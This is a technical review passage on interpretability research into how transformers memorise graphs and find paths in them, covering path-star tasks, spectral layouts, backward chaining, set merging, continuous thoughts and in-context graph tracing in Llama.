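In a path-star graph, separate arms of equal length extend from a root, and the last node of each arm is a leaf. Noroozizadeh and colleagues designed a task in which the prompt contains a leaf and the model must output the path from the root to it. They trained the model on every edge of one fixed graph, in both directions, as two-node sequences, and on the full paths to 75% of the leaves. They tested it on the other leaves, whose arms it had seen only as single edges.

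The first step away from the root is the hard one. With 10,000 arms, a random choice is right 0.01% of the time. Each later node has only one child, so the model can follow the edges. To choose the right arm with an edge table, the model would have to trace the path back from the leaf, one lookup at a time, before writing anything. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that such a chain should become exponentially harder to learn as it grows, because a partly correct chain doesn't lower the loss. Training does fail when the prompt supplies the graph.

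Training succeeded when the graph was stored in the weights. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on graphs with 5,000 arms of five nodes, 10,000 arms of six, or 10,000 arms of ten, counting the root in each arm. Accuracy on unseen paths was far above chance in every case and as high as 100%. The models also learned the first step when it was the only part of the path included in the training loss. Mamba models succeeded too, so the result does not depend on attention.

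A harder version gives every node in an arm two children, so the model must choose between them at each step. Accuracy was also above chance in this version, but the task was much harder when the test paths came from branches with no training paths.

### What the node vectors contain

To see how the models chose an arm, Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared the embedding of each leaf with that of the first node in each arm. Leaves were most similar to the first node of their own arm, even in arms without training paths. In these graphs, a leaf and the first node of its arm are three to eight edges apart, and no edge example contains both. The model can therefore choose the arm in one step by picking the neighbour of the root that is most similar to the leaf.

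In a small transformer that had memorised a cycle of 15 nodes, the similarity between node vectors fell gradually from any node towards the opposite side of the cycle, so the vectors reflected distance as well as edges. Similarity between neighbours alone would not have shown this. If the nodes on a line had the vectors (1,1,0,0,…), (0,1,1,0,…), (0,0,1,1,…) and so on, neighbours would have a dot product of 1 but nodes two steps apart would have a dot product of 0, so the vectors would encode only the edges.

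The researchers also froze the embeddings at their random starting values and trained the rest of the network on the path-star task. The model failed even after 50,000 passes through the data. This is consistent with the model needing the layout, but freezing also removes a large share of the trainable weights, which could contribute to the failure. A more direct test would be to add the difference between two arms' average vectors to a leaf's vector and check whether the model starts down the other arm.

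### Why the layout is hard to explain

Training produces a layout even though an edge table would fit the edge examples just as well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several obvious explanations and rejected them. The layout also appears in models trained only on edges, so path-finding examples are not the cause. When the researchers then trained such a model on the first step, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before deteriorating. Nor do the models lack the capacity for an edge table, since small networks with frozen random embeddings and one trainable layer memorised all the edges of small graphs.

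In a wide network, gradient descent also found the table faster, in two steps compared with 100 or more for the layout. The layout isn't more compact either. By the researchers' formulas, ignoring constant factors, a path-star graph with 10,000 arms of six nodes needs about 16 bits per node as a table and about 34 as a layout.

This last argument holds only for sparse graphs. A table grows with the number of edges and a layout with the number of nodes, so a layout can take less space when nodes have many edges. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on 4,096 items and up to 16 relations, each linking every item to one other at random, which gives a graph with up to 16 labelled edges out of each node. With 16 relations, models with trainable embeddings memorised all the edges with 128 dimensions, while models with frozen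 random embeddings needed 512.

Most of the information was in the item vectors, and a linear formula for each relation could recover the linked item from them. The researchers then froze the trained network, drew new random links and computed item vectors to encode them. The network correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new links. It had therefore learned a general way to select the right part of a vector, not just a table of facts.

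Noroozizadeh and colleagues partly explain the layouts in path-star graphs using Node2Vec, an established method for turning a graph's nodes into vectors. Their version scores edges by φ(u) · φ(v) alone, so it has no matrix in which to store an ordinary edge table. They trained it on single edges, with the same loss as the transformer. Its vectors settled on the few eigenvectors that describe the graph's overall shape, even though they had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes in the small test graphs. A cycle, for example, took up only two dimensions. The researchers call this preference a spectral bias and describe how it develops during training, but they do not have a full proof.

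The transformer's layouts looked similar to Node2Vec's but less orderly, and the researchers conjecture that they are mixed with an edge table. Node2Vec has no edge table, so it cannot explain why the layout predominates over the table in a transformer.

The preference also depends on the training settings. In one simple network trained with a low learning rate, small random starting vectors (standard deviation 0.02) produced a layout, while large ones (standard deviation 1) produced a pure edge table. With the large starting vectors, a higher learning rate, weight decay or dropout made the result more geometric. These networks therefore tend to develop geometric memory under common settings, but they don't always do so.

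A probe that looks for neighbours close together would miss some layouts. In several networks, neighbours were far apart and nodes two steps apart were close, as in the last eigenvector of the four-node line (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27). This zigzag arises because the product φ(u) · φ(u) tends to be large, which would make the model predict that a node follows itself. The zigzag lowers that score. When the researchers added an edge from each node to itself, the pattern usually disappeared.

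### Shortest paths from the positions of edges

Models that read the graph from the prompt may use a related layout. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained small transformers to find shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to ten nodes. Each prompt listed the edges in random order, with a marker token after each edge, then the nodes, the source and the target. One-layer models could not learn the task, but a two-layer model reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs not in the training data.

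Cohen and colleagues examined the hidden states at the edge markers after the first layer and compared them with a spectral embedding of the line graph. The line graph has one node for each edge of the original graph, and it joins two of them if the edges share an end. If one ignores the directions in the five-node example, its edges are 1–5, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. The line graph is then itself a line of four nodes:

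```
(1–5) — (1–2) — (2–3) — (3–4)
```

The researchers reduced the hidden states to the four directions in which they varied most. In a model with four attention heads, the distances between edges in this space correlated at 0.92 with the distances in the spectral embedding.

In the second layer, one head attended to the edges at the current node and another to the edges at the target. From these observations, Cohen and colleagues derived a path-finding rule, Spectral Line Navigation:

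1. Collect the edges at the current node and the edges at the target.
2. Find the closest pair in the spectral embedding, with one edge from each group.
3. Cross the edge in that pair that touches the current node, and repeat until the target.

They use a normalised Laplacian, which adjusts for the number of edges at each node. Its second eigenvector puts edges 1–5, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 at 0.58, 0.41, −0.41 and −0.58. To get from node 1 to node 4, the rule follows the edge closest to 3–4, the only edge at the target. Edge 1–2 is 0.99 away from 3–4 and edge 1–5 is 1.15 away, so the rule moves to node 2. From there it takes edge 2–3, which is only 0.17 away, to node 3 and then moves to node 4.

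The rule found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, almost the same as the model's success rate. But this figure overstates the rule's accuracy, because the researchers chose the number of eigenvectors by what each graph needed for success, which requires knowing the right answer. The second eigenvector alone was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and they used more for the others.

The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. It uses distances averaged over 100 versions of each prompt, with the edges reordered and the nodes renamed. In any single prompt, an edge marker can't contain information about edges listed later, so the complete spectral layout can't exist in one prompt. Vectors that contained only the names of each edge's two nodes would also place edges that share a node close together. In graphs this small, that could account for much of the correlation.

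Cohen and colleagues predicted that the model would need at least as many dimensions as the graph has edges, and a graph with ten nodes can have up to 45. In their tests, models with 64 dimensions learned the task, but models with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 edges. However, any method that gives each edge its own direction in the hidden state would lead to the same prediction. The results support some measure of closeness between edges, but do not establish that the model computes a spectrum.

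### When close nodes cannot reach each other

Distance is symmetric and varies by degree, whereas reachability has a direction and is either true or false. Experiments so far have largely not tested this difference. *Spectral Journey* used undirected graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to include every edge in both directions, because models trained only on forward edges performed poorly on the large path-stars. With edges in both directions, every node can reach every other, and the model's path runs from root to leaf because all the training paths do.

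In a directed graph, distance can give the wrong answer. The five-node example has the edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 1→5. Without directions, it is the line 5–1–2–3–4, and the second eigenvector of its Laplacian puts the nodes, in that order, at 0.60, 0.37, 0, −0.37 and −0.60.

| Pair | Distance | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 0.23 | only from 1 to 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.60 | neither way |
| 1 and 4 | 0.97 | only from 1 to 4 |

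Nodes 2 and 5 are closer together than nodes 1 and 4, but neither 2 nor 5 can reach the other. Any distance cut-off that includes the pair (1,4) also includes (2,5) and (4,1).

Finding a path requires less than this, because the model only has to rank the current node's neighbours. But even the ranking can be wrong. In a graph with the edges s→a, t→a, s→b, b→c and c→t, node a looks like a better step from s to t than b, because a is one edge from t and b is two. But the edge between a and t runs from t to a, so a is a dead end.

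A model can avoid this if it gives each node two vectors, one for its role as the goal and one for its role as a possible next step. The score of a when the goal is t can then differ from the score of t when the goal is a. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, had already found a rule that allows for this. They trained transformers to find paths in directed graphs of 200 nodes without cycles, then analysed a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward part. The model attended mainly to the goal and the current node. The researchers reduced its behaviour to

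```
score(k) = (v_goal + v_current) · e_k
```

where v is the value vector that attention computes for a node and e_k is the embedding of a candidate k. Picking the highest score at each step solved 99.8% of 500 held-out pairs, compared with 99.6% for the model itself. The product v_goal · e_k tended to be higher the closer k was to the goal, measured by the average length of the paths between them.

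Like the simplified model in *ALPINE*, this score has one term for the current node and one for the target, but it has no separate entry for each pair of nodes. Vectors with about 20 dimensions were enough for 200 nodes. All 40,000 pairwise scores are computed from these vectors, so changing a vector to adjust one score also changes others. This may help explain why the model could handle pairs it had not seen. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that the test paths overlapped with the training paths, so the model could join familiar segments, which may also have helped.

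The correlation with path length does not show how the model scores nodes that cannot reach the goal, because those nodes have no path length to it. Khona and colleagues also trained two-layer models to output whether a path existed. These models were more accurate when they wrote out the nodes first than when they answered immediately. That would make sense if closeness can guide each step but does not clearly indicate whether a path exists.

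Positions can represent reachability exactly if the model compares coordinates instead of measuring distance, as with the grids in the previous section. The layout must have enough coordinates for the graph, and the model needs a sharp test for each coordinate.

Following many possible routes at once can also require very large vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues studied questions that follow a chain of k relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". They gave two constructions for answering such questions without intermediate steps, given N items and R relations. One stores the facts in a feed-forward part whose width grows with N·R. The other stores everything within k steps of an item in that item's vector, which takes on the order of R^k · log N dimensions. With 16 relations and three steps, R^k is 4,096. If the model writes out each intermediate item, its vectors only need to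 contain the direct links. In a path-star graph, the vectors can stay small even without writing out intermediate items, because they only have to encode which arm a leaf belongs to.

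## Models that read a graph from the prompt and extend reachability layer by layer

A model that reads a new graph from every prompt can't rely on edges or node positions learned in training. It has to work out as it runs which nodes can reach the target, and its number of layers limits how many times it can join one stretch of path to another. Researchers have traced two ways small transformers do this. Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer model starts at the goal and climbs one edge per layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) examines models that merge sets of reachable nodes, which can double the distance covered with each layer.

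### Backward chaining

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model on 150,000 binary trees, in which a node has at most two children. The goal was always a leaf, a node with no children. The model has 1.2 million parameters and one attention head per layer. Training covered only a tiny fraction of the possible 16-node trees, so memorised answers can't explain the model's near-perfect accuracy on new trees.

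The five-node graph with edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 1→5 is itself a binary tree with root 1. For the goal 4, the prompt would be

```
3 4 , 2 3 , 1 5 , 1 2 | 4 : 1
```

The probes described earlier showed that the first layer combines the two nodes of each edge at the position of the target node, so the position of 4 in "3 4" contains the whole edge. The same layer copies the goal to the final position, where the model must predict the next node. The F1 score of a linear probe that reads the goal from a path position rises from 0.03 to 1.00.

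In the following layers, the attention heads at the final position work as "deduction heads". Each one attends to the edge whose target is the node that the previous layer added, and copies that edge's source:

| Layer | What the head copies from | Nodes gathered at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal, 4 | 4 |
| 2 | edge 3→4 | 4, 3 |
| 3 | edge 2→3 | 4, 3, 2 |
| 4 | edge 1→2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

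Layer 4 reaches node 1, the current node, so the right next step is node 2, which the previous layer reached. Node 5 never appears because no path leads from it to node 4. This method is called backward chaining. It suits trees because every node except the root has exactly one parent, so the backward search never branches, whereas a forward search from the root would have to follow both children.

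The gathered nodes are those with a one in column 4 of the reachability matrix R. Two of these entries, (2,4) and (1,4), are transitive. The prompt contains neither edge, so the model derives both entries by joining other edges.

If this account is right, the head in layer ℓ writes the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, replacing each head's output with the same head's output on another tree that had the same node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal but could differ everywhere else. The model kept close to 100% of its performance for goals up to five edges away, the furthest that six layers can reach.

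On longer paths, the first four layers still fitted the description. Swapping the outputs of the heads in the last two layers made the model predict wrong answers with high confidence, so these heads must do something else when the goal is far away.

### Joining subpaths from spare positions

A path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges. To cover more than five edges, the model uses positions whose content isn't needed, such as commas and edge sources that it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Each register token starts at a node and climbs the tree from there, while the final position climbs from the goal in the same layers.

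Suppose a tree contains the chain 1→2→…→8, the current node is 1 and the goal is 8. After four layers, the final position contains 5→6→7→8. A register that started at node 5 contains 2→3→4→5. The two subpaths share node 5, so copying the register's subpath to the final position extends the path back to 2, which is the correct next node after 1.

A register's starting node can't depend on the goal, because the register comes before the goal in the prompt. It depends mostly on the register's position. In a sample of 1,000 trees, for example, the register at position 36 usually started from node 6, but started elsewhere if node 6 was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the prompt. Node numbers are random, so node 6 can be anywhere in the tree, and whether a register's subpath is useful is partly luck. Using several registers makes it more likely that at least one subpath is useful.

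The evidence that registers contain subpaths comes from the probe described earlier, which read a subpath's adjacency matrix with an F1 of 0.93. Its input was a register's hidden state after layer 4. To label each state, the researchers used the positions the register attended to to work out which subpath it should contain.

This makes the test partly circular. A head that attends to the edge 4→5 is likely to pass on some information about it, so the researchers had reason to expect the probe to find that information at that position. The score also doesn't measure how often a register contains a helpful subpath.

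The probe could still have failed, because attention weights show where a head reads from, but not what it copies or whether the result stays readable in later layers. The attention patterns also supply only the label's starting node and number of steps. The tree supplies the edges, since only one path leads upwards from a given node. The probe result is therefore reasonable evidence that registers contain the subpaths their heads attend to. A more independent test would take only the starting node from the first layer's attention and derive the rest of the label from the tree.

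To find out whether the model uses the subpaths, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' hidden states after layer 4 with those from another tree. They chose cases in which the current node had several children, so that the model had a real choice, and measured how the patch changed its preference for the right child:

| Distance to the goal | Effect of patching the registers |
|---|---|
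| up to 4 edges | none |
| 5 edges | minimal |
| 6 edges or more | significant |

The effect begins at the distance where the model has too few layers to finish chaining backward from the goal. This suggests that the patch didn't simply disrupt the model, which should have done damage at short distances too. But the patch replaced whole hidden states, so the result doesn't prove that the subpaths in them caused the effect. The model's predictions also didn't depend entirely on the registers.

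### A fallback for distant goals

The model also has a fallback that ignores the goal. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each of these edges raises the score of its source and lowers the score of its target, and each node already on the path has its own score lowered. At node 1 of the five-node graph, the heads attend to 2→3 and 3→4. If every contribution has size one, the scores are:

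| Node | As a source | As a target | Already on the path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model picks node 2 because it is a child of the current node and has a child of its own. When the goal is more than one edge away, the right child always has children, so a child that is a leaf must be wrong. This rule doesn't help when both children have children. It works best on long paths because they leave few of the 16 nodes for side branches, so the wrong child is often a leaf.

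Probe results are consistent with this account. A probe for which of the current node's children are leaves had an F1 of about 0.50 after layer 5 and 0.96 after layer 6. Brinkmann and colleagues also repeated the causal scrubbing but left intact what the last two heads read from registers and edge targets. The model then kept most of its performance at all path lengths. This test is easier to pass because it leaves more of the model untouched.

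The training prompts listed edges in random order, but the researchers analyzed only prompts that list them from the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary observations suggest that the model handles other orders similarly, using different registers. The model also had separate tokens for each node as a source and as a target, which natural text doesn't provide.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

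In a general directed graph, a node can have several parents, so a path traced back from the goal can branch. Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on directed graphs without cycles, with up to 41 nodes. Each prompt lists the edges in random order and gives a start and a goal, and the model must output the next node on a path between them. The researchers designed one training set, the balanced distribution, to make shortcuts useless, and the model trained on it solved the task almost perfectly.

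They proposed that the model keeps a set of reachable nodes in the vector of every node. In each layer, a node's vector copies the set of a node at the edge of its own set, and keeps the union of the two. If 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 is reachable from 3, for example, the merge adds 5 to the set for 1. The following table traces an ideal version on the five-node graph, with one vector per node:

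| Node | At the start | After one merge | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} | {1, 2, 5} | {1, 2, 3, 5} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| 2 | {2} | {2, 3} | {2, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} |
| 3 | {3} | {3, 4} | {3, 4} | {3, 4} |
| 4 | {4} | {4} | {4} | {4} |
| 5 | {5} | {5} | {5} | {5} |

The columns cover paths of at most zero, one, two and four edges. The last column is the matrix R when its sets are written as rows of zeros and ones. The steps from one edge to two and from two to four are the repeated squaring from the first section. In the last column, node 4 is in the set for node 2 but not in the set for node 5, so the model can pick node 2 as the next step from node 1 towards node 4. The sets could equally well contain the nodes from which each node is reachable.

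Unlike GPT, the models have no causal mask, so every position can use information from the whole prompt. In a GPT-style model, complete sets could exist only near the end of the prompt. The models also concatenate one-hot vectors for the token and the position instead of adding them, which makes it easier to trace where information comes from.

### Reconstructing the circuit

A probe for reachable sets would show that they are decodable. Saparov and colleagues instead looked for the information that the attention heads use. For each prompt, their method reconstructs the chain of attention steps that leads to the answer:

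1. Run the model and record its hidden states, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight at the final position to zero, and then to the largest value in its row. If either change lowers the score of the predicted node by more than a threshold, count that attention step as important. Raising weights matters because some heads attend to every position except one, and the low weight carries the information.
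3. Do the same in the earlier layers, and also count a step as important if changing it alters an important step in the last layer.
4. Find out what each important step depends on. Replace one node's number with an unused one, or blank out one position's encoding, and check whether the match between query and key changes. Hold the earlier attention patterns fixed so that only this step can respond.
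5. Work up from the first layer. Keep a step only if earlier steps can account for the information it depends on, and drop any step with no route to the answer.

The researchers then looked for merges among the remaining steps. They counted a prompt as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried every node on the start-to-goal path to the final position. They tested 2,000 new prompts, 100 for each lookahead value. Lookahead is the number of steps a model must search ahead to choose the right next node. Path merging explained almost all the prompts for the trained models, but the method did not find it in an untrained model.

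The untrained model is a useful control because it shows that the method doesn't find path merging in every network, but a network trained to solve the task with another algorithm would be a stronger control. The method also discards attention steps that fit neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or the goal, so a model with a high score could still be running other processes. Saparov and colleagues accept that the model may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some prompts.

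The evidence is also stronger for the path than for the rest of the graph. The researchers think the model builds sets for all nodes at once, but the reconstruction drops steps that don't affect the answer, so it can't confirm that nodes off the path have complete sets.

The merges are less efficient than those in the table. Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer, and the share of maximal merges was well below one. Training puts little pressure on the model to merge more efficiently, since it has more layers than it needs for the longest searches in training.

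This inefficiency affects how far the model generalises. A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing beyond that. With perfect doubling, a model that covers 12 steps would also cover 16, because three doublings reach only 8 steps and a fourth reaches 16.

### How much reach a layer can add

In theory, doubling its reach with each layer is about the best a transformer can do in general. Ma and Sojoudi cite Sanford and Fatemi's result that a depth growing with log n is necessary and sufficient for deciding connectivity in a graph of n nodes, though the proof of necessity assumes an unproved conjecture about parallel computing. Backward chaining by one edge per layer is much less efficient, since it needs roughly twice as many layers to cover twice the distance.

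Ma and Sojoudi's own paper, from November 2026, proves how far a transformer can look ahead at each depth, with proofs checked by computer. For every k of three or more, they construct a transformer with k layers that tests, for each child of the current node, whether a path of limited length leads from that child to the target. Counted from the current node, the test covers 1 + 2^(k−3) edges:

| Layers | Backward chaining alone | Ma and Sojoudi's construction |
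|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 8 | 7 | 33 |
| 10 | 9 | 129 |

The first layer copies both ends of each edge to one position, as in the trained models. In the second, the position for an edge u→v receives two sets, one containing u and its direct successors and the other containing v and its direct successors. Each further layer except the last updates both by the rule

```
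S_new(e) = S(e) + Σ S(e)[a] · S(f)     over all edges f = a→b
```

Here S(e)[a] is the entry for node a in the set at edge e. For each node already in a set, the rule adds that node's own set, which doubles the distance covered. The last layer checks whether each unvisited child's set contains the target.

Three layers are not enough to show which child of node 1 leads to node 4 in the five-node graph. The set for child 2 is {2, 3} and the set for child 5 is {5}, so neither contains 4. The model falls back on ordinary depth-first search, which tries unvisited children in numerical order. It chooses 2, which is correct, but if the labels 2 and 5 were swapped, it would enter the dead end first. A fourth layer extends the set for child 2 to {2, 3, 4}, so the model can pick the right child whatever the labels.

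The headline result does not show how large the numbers in this construction become. The entries are counts of walks rather than zeros and ones, and the proof doubles the number of bits allowed for each entry with every added layer. Covering all paths in a graph of n nodes would take only about log n layers, but each entry would need on the order of n log n bits. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, described in the first section, avoids such large numbers but uses two layers for each squaring and extra padding tokens.

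The look-ahead test also gives only a yes-or-no result, so the model doesn't always take the shortest path. If u has edges to v and to the target, and v also has an edge to the target, both of u's children pass a two-step test, and the model may go through v.

Ma and Sojoudi set their construction's weights by hand and, like Saparov and colleagues, use no causal mask. Their proof that training can find the right weights covers only a two-layer model that carries out depth-first search step by step, with the first layer fixed in advance.

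### Continuous thoughts as sets of nodes

A model can also extend reachability by running several times before it answers. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model chooses one token at the end of each run, which commits it to one node. With continuous thoughts, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model skips this choice and uses the output vector of one run directly as the next input.

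Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer with a causal mask can use these vectors to store whole sets of nodes. In their construction, the embeddings u₁, u₂ and so on are at right angles to one another and have length one. After c steps, the thought is the sum of the embeddings of all nodes reachable from the start within c steps, scaled back to length one. For the five-node graph, starting at node 1:

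```
thought 0:   u₁
thought 1:  (u₁ + u₂ + u₅) / √3
thought 2:  (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₅) / 2
thought 3:  (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅) / √5
```

Each edge in the prompt ends with a marker token, and the first layer copies the edge's source and target nodes to that token. In the second layer, the thought, which is a single vector, attends to the edges whose source nodes it already contains and adds their target nodes. The feed-forward part then removes noise and gives all the nodes in the thought equal weight. The thought can therefore follow the branches to nodes 2 and 5 at the same time.

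The model answers by comparing two candidate nodes, exactly one of which is reachable. From node 2, for example, the second thought is (u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/√3. Its inner product is 0.58 with u₄ and 0 with u₅, so the model answers node 4.

Each thought extends the search by one edge, so the number of thoughts needed is at most the graph's diameter, the greatest distance from any node to a node reachable from it. For step-by-step reasoning in ordinary tokens, the best known method for fixed-depth transformers takes on the order of n² steps. Nobody has proved that fewer steps would fail, so this is a difference between known methods and not yet a proven advantage.

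### The inner-product test

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer GPT-style model with continuous thoughts on questions that need three or four steps. It scored almost 100%, where guessing would score 50%. Models of the same size that wrote ordinary reasoning steps, or none, scored about 75%, and a 12-layer model that wrote ordinary steps scored 83%.

To see what the thoughts contained, the researchers computed the inner product of each thought with every node's embedding. This method resembles a probe but has no parameters to fit, so it can't memorise the graph or compute paths by itself. After i thoughts, nodes within i steps of the start had markedly higher inner products than the rest. Nodes on the frontier, exactly i steps away, had the highest values, and among these, nodes on the shortest path to the answer scored highest.

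These results match the theory only in part, because the theory gives every reachable node the same weight. The second layer's attention shows how large the departure is. The table gives the average attention to an edge while the model generates each thought. "Reachable" means that the edge's source was already reachable, and the last two rows are subsets of the row above them:

| Type of edge | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
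|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the best path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

For the first thought, a reachable edge gets about 50 times as much attention as an unreachable one. By the fourth, the ratio is about 2.4, and edges on the best path get nearly eight times the average attention for reachable edges. The later thoughts therefore look more like a ranked list of promising next nodes than a set of all reachable nodes.

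Zhu and colleagues did not settle what causes this. Rewarding the model for predicting the next node on the best path does not seem to explain it, because accuracy stayed near perfect and the inner products looked similar when they rewarded a random frontier node instead.

Inner products also can't show that the model uses every node in a thought. A direct test would be to subtract one node's embedding from a thought and check whether that node's successors disappear from the next thought.

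### Why training produces sets

The same team asked why the sets appear when each training example shows only one path. In *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), they analysed a simplified model in which one number, μ, sets how strongly a thought attends to edges that leave nodes it already contains. If w_v is the weight of node v in the current thought, its weight in the next is

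```
new weight of v = w_v + μ · (sum of w_u over all edges u→v)
```

Suppose a thought contains nodes 1, 2 and 5 of the five-node graph, each with weight w. Node 3 then enters with weight μw, and node 4 stays at zero. Any positive μ adds exactly the nodes one step further.

The size of μ affects the balance between branches. A new node with two edges from nodes in the thought gets twice the weight of a node with one such edge. When μ is large, the model strongly favors the node with more incoming edges, even if the other node leads to the answer.

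Zhu and colleagues prove that μ stays bounded if the next node on the demonstrated path has fewer such incoming edges than some other node, because a larger μ would then favour that other node. If training instead counts every node reachable at that step as correct, nothing penalises a large μ, and it grows without limit.

Experiments with a full two-layer model gave consistent results. The gap in attention scores between frontier edges and other edges levelled off at about 60 after roughly 125 passes through the training data. In a variant that rewarded the whole frontier, the gap kept growing. When the model had trained on at most two thoughts, it already extended the pattern to a third and fourth. This is better evidence that it learned a general expansion step than accuracy on familiar lengths would be.

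### Does a larger model search better?

Saparov and colleagues were pessimistic about scale. When they trained eight-layer models for a fixed amount of training, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. When they fixed the graph size at 31 nodes and varied the model size widely, larger models progressed faster at first but needed no less training to find the full solution. GPT-style models with a causal mask and rotary position encodings had the same difficulties.

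Larger graphs still took longer to learn when the models learned to write out a depth-first search one node at a time, even though three layers were enough at every graph size tested. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall. Saparov and colleagues concluded that increasing scale with standard training would not produce robust search, although they allowed that much larger models might behave differently.

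Later work suggests that the obstacle is training rather than capacity. Ma and Sojoudi's construction covers 33 steps with eight layers. This is more than enough for a graph of 41 nodes, which never needs a lookahead of more than 20 because it must fit both the right path and a wrong one of the same length. Saparov and colleagues enlarged their models mainly by widening the vectors, which adds capacity the task may not need and doesn't make the right weights easier to find.

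Changes to the training signal have made a larger difference. Zhu and colleagues' two-layer model, which used continuous thoughts, beat a 12-layer model that wrote ordinary steps. They trained it in stages, first with one thought before the next node, then with two, and so on. Huang, Zhou and colleagues' two-token training, described earlier, solved star-shaped graphs on which next-token training did no better than chance. Saparov and colleagues had suggested a staged curriculum as a possible remedy.

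These results do not show that the difficulty with larger graphs goes away. Zhu and colleagues' questions needed at most four steps and offered only two candidate answers. Ma and Sojoudi's training theorem covers graphs of any fixed size, but their main experiment used 16 nodes, and the theorem gives no practical estimate of how training time grows with the graph. The finding that scale did not help therefore still holds for small models trained from scratch to predict the next node. It is weak evidence about large pretrained models, which differ in size, data and training method and can write out long searches before answering.

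## Language models that infer a graph from a random walk

The small models in the previous section were trained on graph search and read each graph as a list of edges. Pretrained language models can also pick up a graph from a prompt that never mentions one. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave models random walks over graphs whose nodes were ordinary words, and the words' hidden states gradually became arranged like the graph. Researchers disagree about whether the models infer the graph and use it, or this arrangement is a side effect of copying earlier word pairs.

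### In-context graph tracing

Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid. The prompt lists the words visited by a random walk, which moves from each word to a random neighbour. If the neighbours of "apple" are "bird" and "milk", the word after each "apple" in the prompt is one of those two. The researchers also used a hexagonal lattice of 30 words and a ring of 10. For the ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

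Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers. Its accuracy is the total probability it gives to valid next words. For example, if "bird" and "milk" are the valid words after "apple", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its accuracy is 0.8.

To see how the model arranged the words, Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions of greatest variation. With a long enough prompt, the plot at layer 26 looked like the grid. Early layers still reflected the words' usual meanings. At layer 6, for example, "apple" and "orange" were fairly close together, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, as the graph required.

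Language models already represent the days of the week in a circle. When the researchers put the days on a ring in a shuffled order, the first two principal components of the hidden states kept the calendar order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first and the new ring later, so the largest directions in the hidden states did not always match its behaviour.

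As the prompt grew, the Dirichlet energy fell, so the vectors of neighbouring nodes became more alike. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Four other models from the Llama and Gemma families behaved similarly. Park and colleagues took this order as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict, but the timing alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

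They also compared the model with a simple form of memorisation that is always right if the current word has appeared before and always wrong otherwise. If each of the n words is equally likely at every position, the expected accuracy after l tokens is

```
1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l
```

For 50 words and 100 tokens, this gives 87%. On the ring and the grid, Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, which did not match this curve or a version that required two earlier appearances. This rules out perfect copying after one or two examples, but not copying that becomes reliable only after many repetitions.

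### The energy-minimisation account

Park and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly searches for a low-energy arrangement of the words. Giving every word the same vector would make the energy zero, so their theorem requires the vectors to spread out by a minimum amount in several directions. Under that condition, the principal components of the lowest-energy arrangement are the eigenvectors that make up the graph's spectral embedding. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the first two components and these eigenvectors was 0.93 to 0.95 for the grid and ring, and about 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice.

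The account could also explain the sudden rise in accuracy. Early in a prompt, the edges seen so far may leave the graph in separate pieces. Energy is then zero if all the words in each piece share one vector, so the principal components show only which piece a word belongs to. A layout of the whole graph becomes possible once enough edges have appeared to connect most of the words. Larger graphs did need longer prompts before accuracy rose sharply, but the researchers call the link to connectivity a loose analogy because their graphs were small.

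The theorem describes the lowest-energy vectors, but not how a model arrives at them. Any process that makes neighbours' vectors more alike could produce a similar arrangement.

### Copying pairs and mixing neighbours

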